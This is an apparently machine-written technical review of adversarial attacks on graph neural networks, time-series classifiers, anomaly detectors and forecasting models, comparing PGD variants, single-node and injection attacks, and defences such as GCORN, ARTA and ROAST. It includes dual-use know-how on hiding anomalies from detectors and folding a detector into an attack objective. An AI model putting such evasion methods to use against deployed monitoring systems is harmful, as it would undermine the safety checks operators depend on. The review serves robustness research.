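In a real GCN, the ReLU makes the effect of a change depend on which hidden units are active. The linear model doesn't always give an upper limit on the damage, although Mafi and colleagues state that it does because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If one hidden unit computes $x$, another computes $-x$, and the output adds them, the linear model always gives 0, but the model with ReLUs gives $|x|$, which changes with $x$. The linear weights therefore help predict where an attack will work best, but they don't guarantee safety.

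### What "PGD" means in graph research

A paper on graph models that reports results for "PGD" may have used any of several algorithms. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) describes PGD as modifying "original edges or node features".

 The quickest way to tell the versions apart is to check what they change and how they project.

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the name "projected gradient descent" for an attack on edges. An edge is either present or absent, so a gradient step can't be applied to it directly. The attack therefore relaxes each possible edge change to a value between 0 and 1. If the sum of these values exceeds the edge budget, the projection subtracts the same amount from every value and then clips the results to between 0 and 1. With a budget of one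 edge, for example, the values $(0.9, 0.6, 0.3)$ become about $(0.63, 0.33, 0.03)$. Finally, the attack draws the actual edge changes at random, using the values as probabilities.

In this projection, raising one value can lower all the others, whereas an infinity-norm bound applies to each entry separately. An infinity-norm bound would be useless for edges because adding or removing an edge is a change of exactly 1. A bound below 1 would forbid every change, and a bound of 1 would let the attacker rewire the whole graph.

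Mafi and colleagues cite the same 2019 paper for an attack they call PGD-40, but theirs changes node features. It takes 40 steps under a Euclidean bound.

*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) also cites it, but expands PGD as "Proximal Gradient Descent". This broader method follows each gradient step with a second step that balances staying close to the new point against reducing a penalty. If the penalty is zero inside the allowed set and infinite outside it, the second step is a projection. By contrast, a penalty of 0.1 times the 1-norm turns $(0.3, 0.05)$ into $(0.2, 0)$, while clipping at 0.2 gives $(0.2, 0.05)$. The shared citation suggests that the different name may be a slip, but the name alone is not enough to determine which algorithm the paper used.

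### Attacks through a single node

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do by changing the features of one node. Two of their datasets, PubMed and Twitter, have continuous features. PubMed is a citation network whose features are word frequencies. In the Twitter dataset, the model classifies users as hateful or not.

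Their attack is closely related to PGD. It takes up to 20 steps along the raw gradient, rather than its sign, and clips each entry to the bound. The number of changed features is also limited, so the attack then keeps only the largest changes and sets the rest to zero. On PubMed, the limit is 5% of the features, or 25 out of 500.

The size of the bound is uncertain because the main text gives ε = 0.1 for both datasets, while the appendix lists 0.04 for PubMed and 0.01 for Twitter. Even the smaller value for Twitter is about 11 times the average nonzero feature, 0.0009.

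The table shows accuracy for a GCN and three other common designs. A graph attention network (GAT) uses the features to compute each neighbour's weight, GraphSAGE learns separate weights for a node and its neighbours, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours' vectors rather than averaging them.

| Node that the attacker changes | GCN, Twitter | GCN, PubMed | GAT, PubMed | GraphSAGE, PubMed | GIN, PubMed |
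|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 55.0% |
| Random node within reach | 85.5% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 36.8% |
| Random node, not a neighbour | 87.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% | 72.2% | 37.7% |
| Neighbour with the fewest connections | 55.8% | 66.0% | 51.5% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| The target itself | 80.1% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |

Perturbing a random node lowered the GCN's accuracy only slightly, but perturbing a well-chosen neighbour of the target node lowered it much more. An attacker who knows the graph can pick the neighbour with the fewest connections without computing a gradient. On PubMed, this choice reduced the GCN's accuracy further than choosing by the largest gradient, which left it at 68.5%.

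On PubMed, the direct attack was the strongest against the GCN, as the three-node example would suggest. On Twitter, perturbing the chosen neighbour did far more damage than perturbing the target. Twitter users in the dataset have 45.6 connections on average, compared with 4.5 for papers in PubMed, so the effect in the earlier example of a target with 50 connections may explain the reversal. The Twitter result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points over five runs.

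GIN was the most vulnerable to attacks through a random node. Because it adds vectors without scaling them, its linear version replaces $\hat{A}^2$ with the square of the unscaled matrix. The weights for an end node of the three-node path become 2, 2 and 1, so the neighbour matters as much as the target. GIN was also much less accurate before the attack. For the direct attack, the tables for GIN and GraphSAGE both print 41.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7, so one of these entries may be a copying error.

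Finkelshtein and colleagues also varied ε on PubMed. GAT's accuracy fell sharply as ε grew, while the accuracy of the other three models changed less. This may be because GAT computes its neighbour weights from the features, so an attacker can use the same change to send a harmful message and to increase that message's weight at the target node.

An indirect attack's success rate gets closer to a direct attack's if it can use all of the target's neighbours. Mafi and colleagues compared the two attacks on Cora and CiteSeer, citation networks whose features record only whether a word is present. They attacked 40 correctly classified nodes in each network and allowed five feature changes per target. On Cora, their attack succeeded 23.0% of the time when it changed the target's features and 19.0% when it changed the neighbours' features. On CiteSeer, the figures were 19.5% and 15.5%.

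### Injected nodes

An attacker may be unable to edit existing nodes but able to add new ones, for instance by creating accounts. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, consider this more realistic than editing existing nodes in social networks and recommendation systems, where outsiders generally cannot modify other people's records. Their objection is weaker against single-node attacks, because the attacker may own the node. Finkelshtein and colleagues describe a malicious user who changes their own features by posting a message. Similarly, an attacker who has compromised a sensor could change that sensor's features.

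Injection attacks often optimise the new nodes' features with gradients. Kohli and Sikdar describe one example, TDGIA (2021), as an iterative search over the injected nodes' features and connections using a surrogate model. A new node has no original features to stay close to, so the ε-ball does not apply and the projection only clips the features to their valid range.

When an attacker attaches a new node to one end of the three-node path and targets that end, the new node's weight on the target is 0.340, the same as the original neighbour's weight before the injection. If features run from 0 to 1 and the positive entries of $q$ add up to 5, the best features for the new node add $0.340 \times 5 = 1.70$ to the score. An existing neighbour with the same weight, whose features can each change by at most ε = 0.1, could add only 0.34.

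A new node also alters the averaging. Even if all its features are zero, the target's weights on the original three nodes change from 0.417, 0.340 and 0.167 to 0.389, 0.222 and 0.136. Kohli and Sikdar use effects like this. Their injected nodes have zero features by default, and the attack works entirely through the strength of the new connections. A successful injection is therefore not necessarily evidence about feature attacks, since the new edges may have caused the damage.

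### Defences, and why noise and PGD need the same budget

Abbahaddou and colleagues proposed a defence aimed specifically at feature attacks. They proved an upper limit on how far a feature change can move a GCN's output on average, and this limit contains the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Their model, GCORN, therefore keeps each weight matrix close to orthonormal, which means that it preserves the length of vectors as far as its shape allows. During training, it repeatedly applies the correction

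$$\hat{W}_{k+1} = \hat{W}_k\big(I + \tfrac12(I - \hat{W}_k^\top \hat{W}_k)\big).$$

If the matrix is the single number 0.8, one correction gives 0.944 and the next gives 0.995.

Mafi and colleagues point out that shrinking the weights alone would not help, because it reduces the attack's effect and the true class's lead by the same factor. GCORN both shrinks the weights and evens out how much a layer stretches its input in different directions. But it controls Euclidean length, while the effect of an infinity-norm attack depends on the 1-norm of $q$. With Cora's 1,433 features, a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 can have a 1-norm from 1 to about 38.

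Abbahaddou and colleagues tested the defence on GCN and GIN with two kinds of feature attack. The first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ψ, and the second is the gradient attack they call PGD, with a "perturbation rate" of 15%. They normalised the features so that even word indicators could take continuous values. Each cell gives accuracy without the defence and then with it:

| Dataset and model | Noise, ψ = 0.5 | PGD, 15% | Noise, ψ = 1 |
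|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 68.4% → 77.1% | 54.1% → 71.1% | 41.7% → 57.6% |
| Cora, GIN | 67.8% → 71.8% | 61.4% → 69.5% | 54.5% → 66.7% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 57.8% → 67.8% | 52.3% → 65.6% | 38.2% → 57.3% |
| CiteSeer, GIN | 50.1% → 60.8% | 44.1% → 58.3% | 45.1% → 54.4% |
| PubMed, GCN | 68.3% → 73.1% | 66.1% → 72.3% | 60.1% → 65.8% |
| PubMed, GIN | 72.8% → 74.3% | 70.6% → 73.1% | 67.3% → 68.9% |

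The defence raised accuracy in every attack setting, with gains of 2.5 to 17 points under PGD. It lowered the GCN's accuracy on clean Cora data by only 0.4 points.

The table cannot show whether noise or PGD is the stronger attack, because the order depends on the chosen noise level. On Cora, PGD damaged the undefended GCN more than noise with ψ = 0.5 but less than noise with ψ = 1. The budgets also have no common unit, since ψ is a standard deviation and the 15% is given without a norm. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and across the roughly 3.9 million entries in Cora's feature matrix, the largest single change with ψ = 0.5 would typically be about 2.6.

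A fair comparison of PGD and random noise would give both the same allowed set of perturbations. In the three-node example, suppose $q$ has 100 entries of size 0.1, so its 1-norm is 10. With ε = 0.1, a direct PGD attack raises the score by 0.417. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts it by only about 0.042, and is as likely to help the model as to harm it. Noise ten times larger would typically shift the score about as much as PGD does, so random noise can look stronger in a table with unequal budgets.

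Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate robustness by sampling random perturbations from a ball around the input. This measures how a model behaves under typical changes rather than the worst ones.

Other defences have done less well against feature attacks. Finkelshtein and colleagues tried adversarial training with their single-node attack and found no improvement in robustness on test nodes. They suspected the training sets were too small, and PubMed has only 60 labelled training nodes. They also tested a GCN that replaces averaging with a soft medoid, which gives more weight to vectors near the centre of the group and so should discount an outlier. On PubMed, its accuracy was 65.7% under an attack from a random node and 29.8% under a direct attack. The ordinary GCN did better in both cases, with 74.3% and 46.3%.

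Mafi and colleagues train a model to keep its output stable along one direction, which they calculate from the weights and the number of connections at each node. This raised accuracy under their own attack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. But that attack tries only two points, one on each side of the original features, and the training protects against the same kind of points. They acknowledge they did not test attacks in other directions, so the gain on Cora may not carry over to PGD.

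Feature PGD is also used in contrastive learning, largely for purposes other than defence. Contrastive learning trains a model without labels to represent the same node similarly in two altered copies of a graph. Random alterations often make this task too easy, so some methods use PGD to find a small feature change that makes the two copies hard to match, and train on that pair.

### Recent evidence is mostly about edges

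*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent evaluation, with 453,461 training runs, of which 98,960 evaluated attacks and the rest selected models. The 98,960 attack runs include 9,000 feature attacks, about 9%, although the same table also gives 2,250 as the actual number. All the feature attacks were on models without defences. The benchmark includes GCORN but tests it only against changes to edges, which is not the threat GCORN was mainly designed for.

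Ngo and colleagues found that attack methods ranked in much the same order on features as on edges. Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, had the best average rank, and PGD did substantially worse. This result doesn't show how PGD performs under an infinity-norm bound, because the benchmark's budget limits the total amount of change, which for word indicators means the number of entries that flip. An attack with such a budget has to find the few most useful entries, while an infinity-norm attack can change every entry slightly.

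Feature attacks succeeded on 94.85% of the nodes with the fewest connections and 11.92% of those with the most. This agrees with the linear analysis, in which a few changes have little weight at a node with many neighbours. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that denser graphs are more vulnerable to feature attacks because a change can travel along more paths, but their analysis lets the attacker change every node rather than a few. Even for that attacker, extra edges do not always help, because the total weight stays at 1 in a graph where every node has the same number of connections.

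Mafi and colleagues report newer results for PGD on continuous features, though with a Euclidean bound. On PubMed, a PGD perturbation with a total length of 10 reduced a GCN's accuracy by 64.1 points. Spread over nearly 9.9 million entries, this is a root-mean-square change of only about 0.003 per entry. Their own attack, which uses a formula instead of a gradient search, reduced accuracy by 43.7 points.

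The order reversed on Wisconsin, a small network of web pages where linked pages usually belong to different classes. The formula produced an error rate of 73.7% there, compared with 65.9% for PGD with five random restarts. PGD therefore missed stronger perturbations within the same bound, and its results varied much more between runs.

Feature attacks remain a small part of this literature. Mafi and colleagues list 12 attacks on node classification, including their own. Six change only edges, three inject nodes, two change both edges and features, and only theirs changes features alone.

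## Attacks on time-series classifiers and anomaly detectors

A model that monitors $D$ sensors over a window of $T$ time steps takes as input a $T \times D$ matrix with one column, or channel, per sensor. PGD can change every entry of this matrix, just as it can change every pixel of an image. But sensors have different units and ranges, so most systems rescale the readings before they reach the model, and the attack has to account for that rescaling.

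### Scaling each channel

A common method normalises each channel of each window separately, so a reading $x_i$ becomes $z_i = (x_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in that window. A bound of 0.1 on the normalised scale allows a change of up to $0.1\sigma$ in the original units. If one pressure channel has a standard deviation of 2 bar and another has 0.5 bar, the bounds are 0.2 bar and 0.05 bar. A single bound of 0.2 bar for both would let the attacker change readings in the second channel by up to 0.4 standard deviations.

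Running PGD directly on the normalised values can also produce inputs that could not come from normalising any raw readings. Every normalised channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but most points in the ε-ball around it do not. For example, the readings 18, 20 and 22 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding 0.1 to each normalised value respects a bound of 0.1 but raises the mean to 0.1. If the attacker instead raises all three raw readings equally, normalisation removes the change.

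The attack therefore has to change the raw readings and compute the gradient through the normalisation, including each reading's effect on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to $z_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(g_i - \overline{g} - z_i\,\overline{gz}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the window. Suppose $g = (1, 1, 0.5)$ in the example. An attack that treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as constants raises all three readings by the same amount and achieves nothing. The full formula gives a negative gradient for the first and third readings and a positive one for the second, so the correct step lowers the outer two and raises the middle one.

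In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested PGD on a convolutional network that classifies readings from two radiation monitors. The network helps operators at CERN align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. It correctly classified 93.9% of 296 clean test windows. PGD on the normalised inputs appeared to reduce this to 9.5%, but accuracy was 76.7% when Fink and colleagues passed the attacked inputs through the real preprocessing and checked them against the bounds. Most of the apparent successes were inputs that could not occur or that no longer fooled the network. Some attacks had also changed the zeros that pad short windows to a fixed length.

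The custom bound accounts for both monitors responding to the same beam. It limits the shared part of the perturbation to 0.10 standard deviations and each channel's separate part to 0.02. Each channel can therefore move by up to 0.12, but the two movements can differ by at most 0.04. Accuracy was 79.4% under this bound and 66.9% under an ordinary infinity-norm bound of 0.12, which lets the channels move independently. A second attack library with the same PGD settings left accuracy at 83.8% instead of 79.4%.

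### How the gradient reaches each reading

A convolutional network slides short filters along the series. The network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked has nine convolutional layers, whose filters span 8, 5 and 3 readings in a sequence repeated three times. Each value in the last of these layers depends on at most 40 consecutive readings, and the network averages these values over the whole series before it classifies. In a series of 150 readings, changing one reading therefore affects at most 40 of the 150 values in the average.

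A recurrent network processes the readings in order and updates a hidden state at each step. The gradient for an early reading is a product with one factor for every later step, so it can become very small or very large. In the simple recurrence $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with 144 readings, the gradient of the final state is 1 with respect to the last reading and about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ with respect to the first. The gates in a long short-term memory network (LSTM) let information persist for longer, which usually makes the decay less extreme. The sign step discards these differences in size, as it does with images.

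Transformers connect each part of a series directly to every other part, so distance in time does not by itself weaken the gradient. PatchTST, for instance, splits a series into short patches and computes how heavily to weight the others when processing each patch. Those weights depend on the readings, so the gradient can change considerably as the attack alters them.

### Early results on classifiers

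In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked their neural network on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. With ε = 0.1, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by an average of 43.2% and BIM by an average of 56.89%. On the Ham dataset, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%.

Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with only 24 readings per series, was the second hardest dataset. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues reasoned that fewer readings give the attacker less to change. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the network averages over time, so each reading counts for less in a longer series. But it does apply to ItalyPowerDemand, because each value in the last layer can draw on up to 40 readings and the attacker has only 24 to change.

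The attack used the network's own predictions as labels instead of the true labels. When a prediction is already wrong, the attack pushes the input away from the wrong class, which may correct the prediction. This might be why neither attack reduced accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attacks.

Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared five attacks on classifiers for 71 UCR datasets. They concluded that the Carlini–Wagner attack (the original version, not PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss) did the most damage. For a simple fully connected network, accuracy was lower under Carlini–Wagner than under PGD on 18 of the first 31 datasets, higher on five and the same on eight. Carlini–Wagner's largest advantage was on ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings,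 where accuracy was 29%, compared with 60% under PGD.

The two attacks had different limits, so the comparison doesn't show that Carlini–Wagner searches better. The original Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so it can change a few readings by much more than 0.1. PGD may also have run without its usual random starting points, which would have made it weaker. Its accuracy and standard deviation are identical to BIM's on all 31 of those datasets, which would be surprising with random starts.

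### One step against many in 2026

*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on three types of classifier using three two-class UCR datasets: PowerCons (household power use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (spectrographs of fruit purée). The bound was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. The table shows the percentage of predictions that each attack changed. Iterative FGSM is another name for BIM, run here with 10 steps. The last two columns are for GENADA, a network that learns to generate perturbations, used once or repeatedly.

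| Dataset and model | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA, one step | GENADA, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons, convolutional | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint, convolutional | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
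| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry, convolutional | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

Repeated steps helped the attack in eight of the nine cases. The difference was largest for the convolutional model on GunPoint, where a single step changed 6.4% of predictions and ten steps changed 98.9%. With FGSM alone, the convolutional model appeared to be the most robust of the three models on GunPoint and Strawberry, but under iterative FGSM it was the least robust on all three datasets.

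The exception is the LSTM on PowerCons, where ten steps of iterative FGSM changed only 11.3% of predictions and one step changed 36.1%. The difference is about 45 of the 180 test series, too many to dismiss as chance. The iterative generator changed 67.4% of the same model's predictions, so iterative FGSM evidently missed many perturbations that worked, and its low rate isn't evidence that the LSTM is robust. Athalye and colleagues also list a single step beating an iterative attack as a warning sign of gradient masking.

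Baronov and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so the explanations here are conjecture. The steps may have been too small. Where the paper gives an exact step size for iterative FGSM, it is the bound divided by the number of steps, so a reading reaches the bound only if its gradient never changes sign. If the signs varied at random over ten steps, a reading would typically end about 0.32ε from its original value, while FGSM moves it by the full ε. An LSTM's gradient passes through every later update of the hidden state, so frequent sign changes are plausible. Small steps could also have stopped at a local maximum of the loss that one large step would jump over.

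Overconfidence is a less likely cause. It can make the gradient round to zero, but FGSM uses the same gradient as the first step of the iterative attack and still changed over a third of the predictions.

Part of the gap may come from the measure, which counts every changed prediction, including wrong ones that become right. If a model is 80% accurate, a perfect untargeted attack changes 80% of its predictions and leaves the other 20% wrong, whereas a less effective attack may correct some of that 20%, which raises its score. The paper doesn't report clean accuracies, which would help to separate the two kinds of change. It also doesn't state which bound within the range of 0.3 to 0.4 each result used. Rerunning the attack with more steps, larger steps and random starts would test most of these explanations.

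The generator was usually weaker than iterative FGSM. Averaged over the nine cases, iterative FGSM changed 79.9% of predictions, the iterative generator 73.7%, the one-step generator 70.8% and FGSM 47.5%. The generator's figures are the best results from several architectures, which favours it slightly.

Baronov and colleagues report that, once trained, both versions of the generator were the fastest attacks. The one-step version needs a single forward pass through the generator, whereas iterative FGSM needs ten forward and backward passes through the target. But training took up to 200 passes through the training data, with gradients from the target each time. For GunPoint's 50 training series, that is up to 10,000 gradients, compared with 1,500 to run iterative FGSM on all 150 test series. The generator therefore saves computation only if the attacker has many more series to perturb. This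 training also requires white-box access, although the paper describes its setting as black-box. A second version learns from stored iterative FGSM perturbations instead, so it needs the target's gradients only to create those perturbations.

### Hiding an anomaly or raising a false alarm

Let $s(X)$ be an anomaly detector's score for a window $X$, and $\tau$ the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Detectors that do not use forecast errors often score a window by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses the window and then reconstructs it. An attacker can try to cause a false alarm by starting from a normal window and maximising $s$, or to hide an anomaly by starting from an anomalous window and minimising $s$. PGD can do either by changing the sign of the step, but the attack succeeds only if the score crosses $\tau$.

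A simple detector might forecast each reading as the average of the previous two and raise an alarm if the forecast error, used as the anomaly score, exceeds 1. After two readings of 20, a reading of 20.5 has a score of 0.5. An attacker who can change each reading by up to ε = 0.3 can lower the first two and raise the third, which increases the score to 1.1 and triggers a false alarm. If the third reading is 21.5, the opposite changes reduce its score from 1.5 to 0.9 and hide a real jump. A reading of 22 has a score of 2, which the attacker can reduce only to 1.4, so it still triggers the alarm. If the attacker cannot alter the newest reading, the score can change by at most 0.3.

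Perturbing an autoencoder's input also changes its reconstruction. If the network reproduces the perturbation faithfully, the reconstruction error barely changes. To cause a false alarm, an attacker therefore needs a perturbation that the network reconstructs badly, and to hide an anomaly, the attacker has to move the window towards something the network reconstructs well.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on training data, so about one training window in 20 would trigger an alarm without any attack. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) points out that it also lets larger attacks pass unnoticed.

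### Attacks on three detectors

Tariq and colleagues attacked three detectors with ε = 0.1 on standardised data: MSCRED, an autoencoder; CLMPPCA, which forecasts the readings of a Korean satellite; and MTAD-GAT, which combines forecasting and reconstruction with a graph attention network. In the black-box attack, they computed the perturbations on a simpler surrogate. The table gives F1 scores for two of the detectors. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of anomalies that the detector finds.

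| Detector and data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, synthetic | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, computer servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

PGD multiplied CLMPPCA's average forecast error by a factor of 5 to 42, depending on the satellite subsystem. The satellite's operator was using CLMPPCA, and the detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system after Tariq and colleagues contacted them.

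PGD was at least as damaging as FGSM in every case. It took 40 steps, but each was 0.1, the full size of the bound, so it could not make fine adjustments. A finer search might have done more damage. (*Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) also uses ε as the step size, and its printed formula for PGD omits the projection. Without clipping, ten steps of 0.1 could move a reading by 1.)

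It is less clear which of the two goals the attacks achieved. Tariq and colleagues describe both, but their method increases the loss, which for a forecasting detector should cause false alarms. The forecast errors for CLMPPCA are consistent with this. For MSCRED, they report that every score exceeded the threshold, so the detector flagged everything. Its precision should then be about 0.01, because only 1.1% of the synthetic test data is anomalous, but the paper gives a precision of 0.485 and a recall of 0.500. If these figures are averages over the normal and anomalous classes, they are roughly the scores of a detector that flags nothing. For MTAD-GAT on the Mars rover data, the main text describes many false alarms, while an appendix describes more missed anomalies.

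Their experiments with other norms have a similar weakness. FGSM and PGD with a Euclidean bound had almost no effect on MSCRED, which Tariq and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation. If the Euclidean bound was also 0.1, it allowed much smaller perturbations than the infinity-norm bound did, which may explain the result instead.

### Defences since 2025

Adversarial training works for time series in much the same way as for images. Fink and colleagues took their trained network and continued training it on PGD examples that they computed through the real preprocessing. The bounds in the table are the largest total change per channel, in standard deviations:

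| Bound | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.12 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.24 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Unlike many robust image classifiers, the network lost no accuracy on clean data, perhaps because the additional examples compensated for a small training set. It was tested with PGD, the same attack used in training. This is a reasonable test because the defence adds no component that could mask the gradient, though AutoAttack's results on images suggest that other losses could lower the figures.

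*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) proposes an ensemble that took less than a third as long to train as PGD training. It averages the outputs of six networks, five of which randomly alter their input, for example by adding noise or setting some readings to zero. On the UCR archive, with perturbations limited to ±0.1, accuracy under PGD was 43.7% without a defence, 53.8% with adversarial training and 55.9% with the ensemble. Under BIM, adversarial training did better than the ensemble, at 57.7% against 54.3%. The two attacks differed only in a random start of at most ±0.001, so the change in ranking suggests that neither defence is reliably better.

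The ensemble's results are also harder to trust. Han argues that the ensemble works because randomness keeps the attacker's gradient from matching the network's behaviour on the next run. This is the stochastic kind of gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues defeated on images by averaging the gradient over many random draws. None of the six attacks in Han's evaluation was designed to average gradients this way.

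*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) trains an anomaly detector together with a second network, which is trained to raise the detector's anomaly score. The second network produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each time step, where 1 keeps the readings and 0 replaces them with each sensor's average. The detector learns to keep its score low on both the original and the masked windows. Adding the second network improved detection on unaltered data. Across ten datasets, the average of a measure that combines precision and recall over many thresholds rose from 0.23 to 0.40.

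Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA's robustness only with random noise, including a test that replaced up to 20% of values with extreme ones, and not with PGD or any other gradient attack. ARTA's performance declined more slowly than the detectors it was compared with. Hojjati and Armanfard also prove a limit on how far a perturbation within an infinity-norm bound can change the score, and this limit is tighter when the mask keeps fewer readings. But the detector runs without a mask in use, so every reading counts toward the limit, which therefore grows with the length of the window.

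Another approach is to screen the data before they reach the model. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual patterns with a Fourier transform, which measures regular waves across a whole series, and a wavelet transform, which can also locate short bursts. In tests of seven attacks on six datasets, with ε = 0.1 where the attack takes a bound, the system correctly labelled 40 of the 42 attacked datasets as fully attacked. It also flagged one of the six clean datasets. At ε = 0.01, the detection rate for four gradient attacks fell from over 90% to below 45% with wavelets, and from over 80% to below 60% with the Fourier transform. Such small perturbations probably also fool the classifier less often.

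*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) improves detectors that screen medical readings such as blood glucose by training them on data from the patients whose predictions are least affected by attacks, together with adversarial examples from those patients. Compared with training on every patient, this increased recall by an average of 16.2% for a black-box attack and 3.93% for a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows the medical model but not the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues state that the attacker does not adapt to the detector.

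An attacker who knows about the screening could include it in the objective. For a classifier with loss $L$ and a detector with score $s$ and threshold $\tau$, PGD could maximise

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\max\big(0,\ s(x+\delta) - \tau\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for triggering an alarm. Neither ReLATE+ nor ROAST was tested in this way, so their detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

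*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) includes an adaptive attacker. Its detector uses TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model, to check sensor readings in a control system. The attacker could query the detector but had to keep the alarm rate within its normal level. Under that restriction, the attack shifted the system's state by 0.007 on average, 91 times less than before. The attack estimated its search direction from random trial changes and ran for 20 iterations, so an attacker with access to the model's gradients might do better.

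## Attacks on forecasting models, where one reading enters many inputs

Let $f$ be a forecasting model that predicts the next $H$ values of a series from a window of past readings. The usual loss for an attack on it is the mean squared error,

$$L(\delta) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(f(x+\delta)_h - y_h\big)^2,$$

where $y_1, \ldots, y_H$ are the values that actually follow. An untargeted attack maximises this loss to make the forecast worse. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with a series of the attacker's choice and minimises the loss, which steers the forecast towards that series. PGD can do either, with the same sign steps and clipping as for images.

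Making a forecast as wrong as possible requires more information than steering it to a chosen value. Suppose a model forecasts 20, and the attacker can move the forecast by up to 2 in either direction. The attacker needs only the model to steer the forecast to 22, but must also know whether the actual value will be above or below 20 to maximize the error. If the actual value is 19, a forecast of 22 is off by 3. If it is 21, a forecast of 22 is off by only 1, the same as the original forecast, and the attacker should have chosen 18, which is off by 3.

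More generally, let $e$ be the error without an attack and $s$ the distance the attacker can move the forecast. An attacker who knows the future can raise the squared error to $(|e|+s)^2$. One who guesses the direction gets $(e+s)^2$ or $(e-s)^2$, which average $e^2+s^2$. When $s$ is small relative to $|e|$, most of the possible increase therefore depends on knowing the future. With $e = 1$ and $s = 0.3$, the squared error rises from 1 to 1.69 if the attacker knows the future, but only to 1.09 on average if the attacker guesses.

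Attackers who use the model's own clean forecast in place of the future values, as Zhang and colleagues do, face a technical problem. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = \frac{2}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(f(x+\delta)_h - y_h\big)\,\nabla f(x+\delta)_h,$$

so if $y$ is the clean forecast, the gradient is zero at the original input. FGSM and BIM would never move, whereas PGD's random start avoids the problem. An earlier method that Su and colleagues describe, ADJM, instead trains a classifier to predict whether the attack should push the forecast up or down.

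### Steering a forecast

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, tested targeted attacks on two forecasters, the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear. Their own attack combines the squared distance between the forecast and the target with the difference between their Fourier transforms, so that the forecast also matches the target's regular waves. It takes up to 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each feature, and clips the result to the bound after every step. The table gives the average absolute distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target on four of the six datasets, with ε = 0.25 on normalised data:

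| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformer temperatures, hourly) | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| ETTm1 (the same, every 15 minutes) | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.198 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

Fre-CW came closest to the target on every dataset. The comparison may understate PGD's performance, because the formula Feng and colleagues print for PGD uses the raw gradient instead of its sign.

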